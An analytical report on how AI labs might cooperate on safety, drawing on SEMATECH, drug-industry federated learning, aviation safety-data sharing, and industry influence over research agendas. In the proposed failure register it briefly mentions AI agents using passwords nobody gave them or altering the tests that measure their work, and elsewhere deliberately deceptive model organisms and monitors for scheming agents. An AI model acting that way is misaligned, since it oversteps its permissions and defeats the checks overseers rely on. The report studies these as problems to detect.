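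Consortia that did more basic research also did better, according to a survey of research managers that covered a smaller group of projects. Budget size seemed to matter little, though the budget data were poor. Before 1990, patents from joint work often belonged to the consortium instead of the company that made the discovery. Members' extra patenting flattened out around the time a typical project was ending and then rose sharply, which suggests that companies held back discoveries until they could own them.

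By these measures, frontier labs are very good partners because their technology is similar, but very bad ones because their products are too. They would do best with joint research that draws on their common technology and doesn't affect sales, such as theoretical work on alignment or tests for dangerous knowledge of biology. The comparison with chip makers is loose, because companies seldom patent safety findings.

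### What AI labs have and lack

SEMATECH had five advantages that helped rivals work together.

| | Chip makers | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Common suppliers | 138 American firms in an allied suppliers' group | Partly, in outside groups that test models |
| Measurable goal | By the end of 1992, make chips with features 0.35 microns wide, using only American equipment | Mostly lacking |
| Foreign rival | Japan, ahead in manufacturing | China, close behind in capability |
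| Public co-funding | About half of the budget | On a small scale |
| Legal shelter | The 1984 research act | The same act, as amended |

Outside groups that test models, such as Apollo Research, METR and SecureBio, are the labs' closest equivalent to equipment makers. Several labs can use the same test, just as several chip makers could use the same etching machine, and a pooled fund that pays for tests resembles SEMATECH after 1989. Alignment methods are more like the chip makers' recipes, because labs build them into their own training. SEMATECH is therefore a much better precedent for sharing tests than for sharing ways to train models. It is also a poor precedent for long-term research among rivals, because most of its work was with suppliers and lasted one to three years, according to a grant summary in the database Grantome.

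Chip makers could all measure progress in microns, so SEMATECH could set milestones for each project. It cut its active projects from about 60 in 1990 to 37 in 1992 to concentrate on the most important. AI labs can set similar targets for narrow problems, such as how often a filter misses a known jailbreak. But they don't agree on how to measure whether a model's reasoning is readable, let alone whether the model is aligned.

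SEMATECH worked on manufacturing, where Japan led, so every member could see how the research would help against Japan. Safety research doesn't obviously help an American lab stay ahead of DeepSeek, and fear of falling behind may push labs to spend more on capability instead. Excluding foreign companies is also a bigger problem in AI safety. American chip makers lost little by refusing Japanese-owned applicants, but an attacker who can't misuse an American model may be able to use a Chinese one.

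The closest parallel between chip makers and AI companies is legal. Moore recalled that before SEMATECH, fear of antitrust cases had kept chip makers from talking properly except at certain conferences. AI companies can use the same act that chip makers used, although they worry about its gaps.

Public money may have mattered more. The panel's moderator, Clark McFadden, thought that SEMATECH would probably not have formed without the government, whose involvement made companies feel they had to take part. Irwin and Klenow argued that companies don't need a subsidy to avoid duplicating research, since avoiding duplication is already profitable. But GAO had accepted in 1989 that benefits to the wider public, such as national defence, could justify a subsidy. That argument is stronger for AI safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who will never be the labs' customers.

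SEMATECH spent $990 million between 1988 and 1992. The AI Safety Fund's grants and the Alignment Project total roughly $45 million, which SEMATECH would have spent in less than three months at that rate. Adjusting for inflation would widen the gap. If Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each paid SEMATECH's maximum annual dues of $15 million, they would contribute $60 million a year, more than the two funds' total. The government also matched what the chip makers paid to SEMATECH.

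## How drug companies and airlines share research and safety data

SEMATECH's members cooperated best when they shared knowledge about other companies' machines, but drug companies and airlines have found ways to share their own confidential data. Drug companies wanted to learn from rivals' experiments without seeing them. Airlines needed crews to report their own mistakes, which people rarely do if they could lose their licence. AI companies face both problems, because their records of attacks and failures would help rivals but also contain customers' private conversations and embarrassing facts.

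### The Structural Genomics Consortium

The Structural Genomics Consortium is a non-profit research organisation that drug companies, charities and governments have funded since the early 2000s. It works out the three-dimensional shapes of human proteins. Chemists use these shapes to design molecules that attach to the proteins and might become medicines.

Members nominate the proteins they want the consortium to study. The consortium keeps the combined list confidential, because rivals could guess from a company's choices which drugs it hopes to develop. When its scientists solve a protein's structure, they put it in a public database without patenting it, so companies that paid nothing can use it too.

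Members still benefit from funding the consortium, because it works on proteins they care about and they can patent any drug they develop with the results. The precompetitive research covers the protein, which everyone can study, but not the molecule that acts on it, which one company can sell. Doing without patents on the shared research also avoids disputes over ownership, which may have led members of some Japanese consortia to hold back discoveries.

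AI labs already pay into funds whose grantees publish their work, but they could also nominate research questions confidentially, as drug companies do with proteins. A lab that suspects its models are learning to hide mistakes could nominate that question without admitting to the problem, and outside researchers could study it in models with public weights. If six labs nominated ten questions each, readers of the combined list would struggle to tell which lab had nominated which question. The method would suit faults that many models share, because a finding about one AI model may not apply to its successor, whereas a protein's shape stays the same.

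### Training on rivals' data without seeing it

Drug companies run laboratory tests to see whether a molecule affects a protein or damages cells, and use the results to train models that predict how untested molecules will behave. More data makes the predictions better. But most of these results are for molecules the companies haven't patented yet, so they won't show them to competitors.

In MELLODDY, a three-year project with European public funding, ten drug companies trained a shared model on about 20 million compounds while each kept its data to itself, a technique called federated learning. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how they did it.

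Each company's model had two parts. The trunk turned a description of a molecule into a set of general-purpose numbers, and the head used those numbers to predict the results of the company's own tests. All ten companies shared one trunk but kept their heads private, so none had to reveal what it was testing for. Training went as follows:

1. Each company prepared its data with the same software, and removed the chemical structures and the names of the tests. Only numerical descriptions and results remained.
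2. It ran a small batch of its molecules through the model, in its own section of a cloud computing system.
3. It compared the predictions with the real results and calculated how to adjust the trunk and the head to reduce the errors. It adjusted the head straight away.
4. It disguised its changes to the trunk with random numbers and sent them to a central server.
5. The server added up the ten sets of disguised changes and sent back the total.
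6. Every company removed the remaining disguise, made the same change to its copy of the trunk, and started on the next batch.

The disguise works because the random numbers cancel out. Suppose three companies want to change one number in the trunk by 4, 1 and −2. The first and second agree on a random number, 7, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The first and third do the same with 5, and the second and third do the same with 3. The companies then send 16, −3 and −10, which are meaningless individually but add up to 3, the same as 4 + 1 − 2. In MELLODDY, the companies also added a number that they all knew but the server didn't, so the server couldn't even read the total.

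The companies were this careful because anyone who saw a single company's changes could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether that company had trained on a particular molecule. A company that examined the total of all the companies' changes might still detect that someone had used the molecule, but not which company. This protection would fail if one company dropped out, because the others could compare the totals before and after, so all ten had to take part in every round.

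### A small gain for everyone

The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports that all ten companies got better predictions. Oldenhof and colleagues found a typical improvement of 4% in sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2% in estimating how active they are. The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions grew by about 10%.

The first two figures are smaller than they sound, because they are percentages of the gap between a company's original score and a perfect one. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review, calls the gains modest and reports that the companies' own models already scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on sorting molecules, where 1 is perfect. For a company that started at 0.70, closing 4% of the remaining 0.30 would raise the score by 0.012, to 0.712.

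The gains were markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Adding more data kept improving the predictions, but by less and less. Computing in the third year cost $1.19 million, which is little for an industry that spends billions bringing a drug to market. The work was slow to organise because one company's error could force all the others to repeat their steps, and at least three companies had to review every change to the code. Nobody has shown that the better predictions led to a better medicine.

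MELLODDY's disguise protected companies' secrets, but it also hid how much each company had contributed, which made free-riding harder to detect. A company with poor data got the same trunk as one with excellent data.

Drug companies have nevertheless kept using the method. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes a pilot called FAITE, in which five companies are testing the method on biologic drugs such as antibodies. Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models if they let Lilly train those models on their data. Some safety data needs less elaborate protection. In an earlier European project, eTRANSAFE, companies shared more than 10,000 drug safety studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*.

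### A shared filter for attacks on AI models

AI labs could use MELLODDY's method to train a filter that recognises attempts to misuse their models. Every lab would start with the same small language model as the trunk, add a private head for its own rules, and train on its own logs of attacks. A trick tried on one lab's chatbot could then improve the other labs' filters. Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) can already exchange jailbreaks in confidence, so a shared filter would be worth building only for training on material they can't hand over, mainly customers' conversations.

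Labs disagree about what counts as misuse, but private heads would accommodate much of that disagreement. One lab could block questions about picking locks while another allowed them, and both could still use what the trunk had learned about disguised requests.

The small number of labs is a bigger obstacle. A company that finds traces of another company's data has nine possible sources to consider in a group of ten, but only two in a group of three. If only two labs take part, each can subtract its own changes from the total and see the other's exactly, so disguising the changes doesn't hide them. A language model might also memorise passages from the logs, including instructions for a weapon, and every participant would have a copy of the trunk.

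The filter would also need frequent retraining because attackers change their methods constantly. MELLODDY did one large run a year, on results the companies had collected over decades. Computing time wouldn't prevent monthly updates. Training a MELLODDY model usually took between a day and a half and 11 days, with about 20 passes through the data at 1.7 to 12.9 hours each. Agreeing on the data and checking the code every month would be harder.

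The labs could test at little expense whether the filter was worth building. Each lab would keep the newest attacks it had recorded out of training, train one filter on its own older logs and another jointly with the other labs, and compare how many of the new attacks each filter caught. Large labs already see many ordinary jailbreaks, so the gain on those might be as small as MELLODDY's. The gain could be larger for rare attacks, such as attempts to get help with a biological weapon, because each lab has few examples.

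### How airlines pool their mistakes

Two airliner crashes in 1996 killed 340 people in the United States. The next year a White House commission told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80 percent within a decade. The FAA and the industry responded by forming the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which studies the causes of accidents and agrees on ways to prevent them.

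As accidents became rarer, CAST had fewer to learn from, so in 2007 the FAA and the industry started Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which looks for danger in ordinary flights. Seven airlines signed up at first, according to the timeline in ASIAS's *About* section. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that by 2018 ASIAS had data from 46 airlines, and that the operators supplying data accounted for 99% of American airline flights. They send flight recorder data and crew reports, and ASIAS adds air traffic controllers' reports, radar tracks and weather records.

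MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds and analyses the data. It removes names and other identifying details, then combines the sources to reconstruct what happened on a flight. Under the principles in ASIAS's *About* section, each contributor still owns its data, no other participant can look at it directly, and nobody may use it to punish anyone. The FAA pays for the programme, but according to the business aviation association NBAA, airlines accept MITRE as a trusted third party because of its unusual position. MITRE has since helped set up a similar partnership in which American health insurers and government agencies pool data to detect fraud.

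One of the first ASIAS studies examined the system that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. Crews had reported warnings that seemed wrong. A single airline might have blamed its own equipment or training, but with the airlines' pooled data, analysts could identify the conditions that set off warnings when the aircraft was in no danger. CAST then agreed on changes to the system, and after airlines adopted them, crews reported fewer false warnings.

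Today a working group first checks a suspected problem, and a safety team decides whether to enter it in a national register for further study. CAST or a similar group then develops the fix, and ASIAS tracks whether the problem becomes less common. Airlines can also compare their own figures with an industry average.

The fixes are voluntary, but FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks, and may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't.

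### Protection for people who report

Airlines and their employees would share much less if the FAA could use their reports against them, so several rules limit how it can use the information.

The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) set out the rule for flight recorder data from approved programmes. Individuals can also send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot revoke a pilot's licence. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, written for drone operators, lists the conditions under which someone who reports a violation avoids a penalty.

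The newest rule covers information that companies share through the US Aviation Safety Team, an umbrella group that includes CAST and now oversees ASIAS. The FAA proposed the rule in August 2025 and finalized it on 28 October 2026, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan 2026).

| Information | Protection | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Flight recorder data | The FAA won't use it in enforcement against the airline or its employees | Criminal or deliberate acts |
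| Reports to NASA within ten days | No fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds a violation | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, signs of incompetence, or another violation in the previous five years |
| Information shared through the US Aviation Safety Team | Generally exempt from freedom-of-information requests, with no time limit | Possible crimes, falsification, recklessness, substance abuse |

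The exceptions stop companies and crews from using a report to excuse serious misconduct, but they leave some uncertainty. FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) excluded reports that generally show "a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility", and an official could apply those words to many honest mistakes.

### How much credit the programme deserves

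The FAA reports that the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". MITRE's programme manager for ASIAS attributes the whole reduction to CAST in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* (McCollum).

The FAA's version is easier to defend. Equipment improved over the same period, including the terrain warning systems themselves, and there was no comparable American airline industry without CAST to measure against. CAST probably sped up the adoption of some of this equipment, but nobody can say what share of the 83% it caused.

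ASIAS started only in late 2007, so it deserves almost none of the credit for that 83% fall, and the figure should not be cited as evidence for pooling data. The evidence for ASIAS comes from individual fixes, such as the one for false terrain warnings. By 2018 CAST had adopted more than 100 safety measures, and the latest 22 drew on ASIAS data. In 2014 it adopted the first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, before any accident or incident had exposed the problem.

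ASIAS also missed a serious danger. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. A year later Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, told the Senate that pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024 (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). She said position data showed that an airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile and 400 feet of each other an average of 390 times a month. ASIAS had access to this data but wasn't actively monitoring it.

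The Army didn't take part in ASIAS. Helicopter operators often didn't know that they had set off collision alarms in airliners, and when one found out, it changed its procedures. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or track trends. The NTSB recommended an objective definition and a public database of close encounters. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy was still urging the FAA to adopt a simple definition in February 2026.

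### A register of AI safety failures

The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) draws lessons for AI from aviation, including that companies should not compete on safety. OpenAI has also cited airlines as a precedent, but there is no sign that frontier labs are pooling records of their models' failures through a neutral body. A register modelled on aviation's ASIAS would go further than the Frontier Model Forum's exchanges or the flaw-reporting office that Longpre, Appel and their co-authors proposed, because analysts would search the combined records for patterns.

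It could work like this:

1. A lab, or a business that uses its models, files a record within ten days of discovering a failure. The record describes the task, what the AI could access, what it did, and how someone noticed.
2. A non-profit with no AI products removes the reporter's identity, but keeps a sealed way to contact the people involved.
3. Analysts look for failures that recur in different companies, and warn everyone who might have the same problem.
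4. Engineers from several companies agree on a voluntary fix, and the non-profit checks whether the failure becomes less common.

The hardest part would be deciding what to report. The FAA lacked a standard definition of a close call between aircraft, even though their positions can be measured. If an AI agent finds a password in a file and uses it to finish its task, companies may disagree about whether that is initiative or a security breach. The register should therefore begin with a few events that reviewers can check, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it or altering the test that measures its work. Companies would also have to report how many tasks their agents had done, because ten failures in a thousand tasks is a far higher rate than ten in a billion.

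With so few frontier labs, removing names wouldn't hide much. Suppose three labs of equal size learn that they average five failures per million tasks. A lab that had two failures per million can work out that the other labs average 6.5. Aviation also has only a few large manufacturers, but ASIAS protects the airlines without concealing the type of aircraft. In 2019 it studied the risk of a fault in the Boeing 737 MAX. AI labs are more like Boeing, and the businesses that use their models are more like airlines. The register could name the model in a report but hide which of thousands of possible businesses filed it. A lab's own reports about training and internal use couldn't be made anonymous in the same way, so they would depend on legal protection.

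That protection might appeal less to a lab than to a pilot, who reports partly to escape a known penalty for breaking a specific rule. A lab may worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity. A law could stop claimants from using the register's records in court but let them use the same facts found elsewhere. It would need exceptions like aviation's for recklessness and falsification, or a company could report a danger it had no intention of fixing and use the report to protect itself.

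Models also change faster than aircraft. CAST adopted its first fix for terrain warnings about a year after ASIAS finished the study, and efforts to reduce the risk of collisions on approach to Denver took a decade. An AI model may be retired before a committee meets to discuss it. The register would therefore be most useful for mistakes in how companies train, test and monitor models, since these can recur with every new version. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally graded chains of thought in training. If the first company to notice had quickly warned the other, the other could have searched its own training runs sooner.

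That kind of mistake would also suit a one-year trial, because a company can check its records to see whether it happened. The trial would have achieved something if one lab's report led another to discover a fault of its own.

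## Who sets the research agenda when industry pays and co-writes

A neutral body such as MITRE can stop airlines from seeing each other's data, but somebody still has to decide which dangers it looks for. In AI safety, companies fund some of the research, write much of it, and own the models it examines. They could use this position to get researchers to study what suits the companies instead of what the researchers would otherwise have chosen.

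It is hard to tell whether a company's funding has steered a researcher's work or supported work the researcher already wanted to do. A biologist who fears engineered viruses and an AI lab that fears being blamed for one will both want a better virology test for AI models. They would produce the same paper in either case, so the paper can't show whether the lab's money changed the biologist's plans.

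The question is unsettled in other fields too. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies found that company links skew university research towards private needs, while others found no significant skew. The studies relied on surveys, interviews and case studies, which is a weakness because university researchers may not notice what influences them.

### Five routes of influence

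Companies can influence safety research through grants, co-authorship, access to models and computing power, hiring, and the choice of benchmarks. Many facts that critics cite as evidence of steering would look the same if researchers and companies simply cared about the same things.

| Route | Consistent with shared interest | Better evidence of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | A fund pays for topics its donors worry about | Proposals on awkward topics lose to others that reviewers scored lower |
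| Co-authorship | Company and outside authors recommend the same priorities | Drafts show that an employer had a finding or recommendation removed |
| Access | Researchers study the models they can get | A company refuses requests that might embarrass it and grants similar ones that wouldn't |
| Hiring | People join a lab that already works on their subject | People drop a subject after joining, while similar people outside continue with it |
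| Benchmarks | Labs report tests that everyone uses | A lab drops a test because it did badly, or promotes one that any stronger model will pass |

A fund could often supply the missing evidence about its grants by publishing how many proposals it received on a topic. The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals on synthetic content, but none of its 11 second-round titles mentions the subject. A lack of such grants would suit companies that sell image generators. If 25 of 100 equally good proposals had been about synthetic content, the chance that none of the 25 would win one of 11 awards would be about 3.5%, low enough to need an explanation. If only five had been about synthetic content, the chance would be 55%, so the result would be unsurprising. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) hasn't published the number of proposals on synthetic content.

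Even that number would not reflect any earlier steering. If a call for proposals leaves out a subject, few people will apply to study it, even if the reviewers are perfectly fair.

Access gives companies more direct control. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, write that universities' partnerships with AI companies typically come with tight limits and require the company to approve publication. A company that can veto a paper rarely needs to, because researchers who want to keep their access can guess which questions to avoid.

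### Industry's growing share of AI research

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that companies had come to dominate the computing power, data and skilled people that AI research needs, and were increasingly dominating its results. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces the article.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry | 21% in 2004 | Almost 70% in 2020 |
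| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author | 22% in 2000 | 38% in 2020 |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 |
| Time that industry, alone or with universities, held the record on 20 benchmarks | 62% before 2017 | 91% from 2020 |

In many sciences, universities do most of the basic research and companies apply it. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that this division doesn't work in AI, because the models that companies sell are often the ones that advance basic research. Google's researchers invented the transformer, for example, and companies used it in products almost immediately. Companies that dominate applied work can therefore also shape basic research.

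These figures are old, but the situation has not changed much. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry produced 90% of notable AI models by 2024. This does not indicate a decline from the earlier 96%, which covered only the largest models.

A large share of the resources gives companies the means to steer research, but it isn't evidence that they do. A graduate who joins Anthropic to work on interpretability may do the same research there as they would have done at a university, with more computing power. Detecting steering would require following a group of researchers for several years and comparing their publications before and after they joined a company with those of similar researchers who stayed at universities.

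*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares papers by who funded them. Papers funded by large technology companies get more citations, but they are also more insular and rely more on recent work. This could mean that company money narrows what researchers read, or that companies fund the fastest-moving subjects, where older work goes out of date quickly.

### Which safety topics companies publish on

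*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts by topic 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper was included if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked at one of the three. Better use of human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, interpretability for 24%, robustness (good behaviour on unusual inputs) for 13%, and safety evaluations for 11%. The count leaves out any research the companies may have done but not published.

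Delaney and colleagues then asked how each topic might benefit companies' reputations, legal obligations and the usefulness of their products. Work on human feedback helps with all three, because it makes a chatbot less offensive and more helpful. Companies have less to gain from research on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise flawed so they can study the flaw, much as biologists use mice. Such experiments could alarm the public, encourage regulation, and make a company look negligent if a customer's model later failed in a way the company had already produced in its laboratory.

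From these incentives, they predicted which neglected topics would stay neglected. Two years later, some of the predictions can be checked.

| Topic | Papers out of 80 | Prediction in 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | 1 | Companies would stay reluctant, with Anthropic a possible exception | OpenAI studied emergent misalignment in 2025 and trained copies of o3 on invented beliefs with Apollo Research in 2026 |
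| Safety when AI systems interact | 0 | More relevant to companies, but obstacles would remain | Google DeepMind joined a funding call of up to $10 million |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | Companies' interest would stay low | The Alignment Project funded LawZero's design |
| Controlling models that might be misaligned | 0 | Companies might take it up if outsiders showed that it worked | The AI Safety Fund paid Apollo to build monitors for scheming agents |

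The prediction about model organisms looks wrong for OpenAI, which had strong commercial reasons to avoid the subject. Commercial incentives therefore don't reliably predict what a lab will study, perhaps because its researchers have views of their own. The other three rows fit the predictions better. In all three, companies or pooled funds paid outsiders to study topics the labs had published little about. A donor that wanted to keep the field on its favourite topics would have little reason to fund such work.

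### The gap after release

Delaney and colleagues counted only research on developing safe models. Strauss and colleagues also looked for research on what happens once people use those models. They compared papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of the 9,439 papers on generative AI as being about safety or reliability. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

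By this count, the companies wrote fewer than half as many papers on generative AI as the universities but got about 120,000 citations, compared with the universities' 79,000. The companies' safety research was mostly about alignment and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and harms, and found them in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

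| Subject | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Sycophancy, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Audits and disclosure | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% |

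Companies gave twice as much attention as universities to invented facts and coding errors, which customers complain about, and much less to misinformation, which mostly hurts people other than the customer, as one would expect if sales influence research. But the universities neglected many of the same subjects, and there was no real difference on manipulative behaviour. None of the papers covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, even though parents were already suing Character.ai over bots that had allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

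Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an "ideology" of existential risk, which they say spread from companies to universities. Their data can't distinguish this explanation from simpler ones. University researchers may avoid the subject because they can't see how people use ChatGPT, whatever they believe about existential risk. The keyword search is also crude. For medicine, they searched for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so they could have missed a paper about patients. Their count also ends before OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for sycophancy towards users with delusions.

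The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation helped fund the study, which sharply criticizes AI companies' research. The foundation also joined AI companies in paying for safety research through the AI Safety Fund.

### Benchmarks that reward general ability

A company can also influence a field by making a particular score the measure of success. Researchers work to raise that score, and funders can see who has done so. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. If they don't, a company can raise its safety scores by training a bigger model, then announce progress on safety without having done any safety research.

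They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. This was a weighted average of its results on tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. With n models, and a difference of d places between a model's two ranks, the measure of agreement is

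1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose two lists rank five models in the same order, except that the top two are swapped. Those two models each differ by one place, so Σd² is 2 and the result is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%. In the table, a higher score on a test always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Agreement with capability |
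|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives helpful answers in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists disguised harmful requests | −31% |
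| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make a biological weapon | −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability. For comparison, ordinary capability tests agreed with one another by 67.5% on average. That comparison is slightly unfair to the safety tests, because almost any test agrees better with a broad average than with another single test. Still, a safety test that agrees with general ability by 89% has little room to measure anything specific to safety.

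A high correlation with capability means that the problem will probably shrink as models improve, so a grant would do more good on sycophancy or weapons knowledge, which got worse with capability in the models tested. The property can still matter, since people are better off if models repeat fewer misconceptions, whatever the cause. The models date from 2024 and earlier, so the individual figures are out of date, but the method would work equally well on today's models. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test report its correlation with capability.

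Ren and colleagues give one example that looks like misuse. BBQ, a bias benchmark, uses ambiguous questions to test for prejudice and includes clear ones for contrast. Google DeepMind cited high scores on the clear questions as a safety result, although those scores had a 77% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake, and it may have been nothing more. They also point out that academics, like companies, have a motive to describe ordinary capability research as safety research, because doing so can win them grants.

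### Cigarettes and car exhaust

In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies and a public relations executive, John W. Hill, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill had persuaded the company heads that funding science would help them more than avoiding it, because they could use it to create doubt about whether smoking causes disease.

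The council could do this without anyone faking a result, because scientists could do honest work on other questions while the companies took credit for supporting research. A 1963 memo from the law firm Covington & Burling, quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, described most of the council's research as broad and basic, and "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory". Judge Gladys Kessler, who ruled against the industry in 2006, called the committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle".

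*Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* describes how another tobacco-funded body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, paid for asthma studies that played down the harm of secondhand smoke to residents of inner-city housing. A legal settlement dissolved both bodies in 1998, and Kessler's ruling banned American tobacco companies from re-creating them, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts.

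Food companies show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry. Lack of exercise and highly processed food both affect obesity, but 40% of the projects concerned lack of exercise and only 10% concerned highly processed food, the factor for which the industry is responsible.

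Outsiders can describe the tobacco industry's methods in detail because courts, Congress and leakers made internal documents public. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used such documents, including some from an anonymous source, to examine how the industry's lawyers helped choose research projects. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* stresses that nobody could have worked out how the industry's methods operated without internal documents. No comparable archive exists for AI companies, so the absence of damning memos is weak evidence that they behave well.

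The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, also takes money from an industry whose products do harm. Vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) jointly fund it. Cohen, Zeller and colleagues, in *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs*, call it a respected source of funding and suggest it as a model. One of the seven authors worked there, so their praise isn't impartial, but they explain how the institute operates. Its mission sets the limits of its research. Sponsors and many other interested groups can comment on a draft plan, but a research committee then sets the final priorities without them. Scientists compete for grants, independent reviewers judge the proposals, and the winners own their data and can publish what they find.

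Two of these rules probably mattered most. Sponsors could argue for a topic but not choose it, which prevented the kind of diversion the tobacco council practised. A regulator, the EPA, also paid part of the cost, whereas none of the tobacco council's sponsors wanted unfavourable findings. If a vehicle maker had pushed the institute into flattering results, the EPA would have stopped believing them, and the company would have lost its reason for paying.

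### The AI funds by the same rules

| | Council for Tobacco Research | Health Effects Institute | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Tobacco companies | Vehicle makers and the EPA | AI companies and philanthropists | Governments, AI companies, philanthropists and investors |
| Who decides on topics | The industry | A research committee independent of sponsors | The FMF, since the Meridian Institute closed | AISI |
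| Who picks the projects | Industry lawyers had a role | Independent reviewers | Reviewers whom the FMF hasn't named | Expert reviewers and a moderation board, with funders free to add their own scores |

The Alignment Project is much closer to the Health Effects Institute. A government body runs it, and it receives public money as well as company money. It falls short by letting each funder score applications. AISI could fix this by letting companies comment on the list of topics but not score applications.

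The AI Safety Fund was closer to the institute when Meridian ran it than it is now that the companies' own industry body does. The philanthropic donors partly offset the companies' influence, but at least one of them, Jaan Tallinn, has ties to the industry. He led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

The tobacco council avoided testing whether cigarettes cause cancer, whereas the AI Safety Fund used early grants to pay SecureBio and Nemesys Insights to write tests for dangerous biological knowledge in AI models. A high score on such a test is among the worst findings anyone could report about a donor's product. AI companies also warn publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, while tobacco companies denied that cigarettes were harmful. The fund's structure is weak, but nobody has produced evidence that its donors have abused it.

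Cohen and colleagues argue that even unconditional funding can influence researchers, because they feel obliged to the donor, know its priorities or hope for another grant. Good rules may not remove this influence. Any voluntary fund, including the Health Effects Institute, has this weakness because sponsors can stop paying if they dislike the results. A tax or licence fee would prevent sponsors from withdrawing their money. California has long paid for tobacco research from a dedicated tax, and the tobacco companies have no say in it.

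### The case for letting companies lead

There are good reasons to give companies a large part in setting the agenda, and the best is that they often see a problem first. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that they had accidentally graded chains of thought in training, which no outsider could have discovered. Only OpenAI had the intermediate versions of o3 that Apollo needed to show how the grader's influence grows. If outsiders alone had chosen the topics, they might not have known these questions existed.

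Companies also publish more on safety than their critics sometimes suggest. Strauss and colleagues themselves classed 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI as safety and reliability research, compared with 12% of the universities'. Companies' neglect of a subject is therefore only part of the problem, since professors mostly don't study misinformation either, although they are free to.

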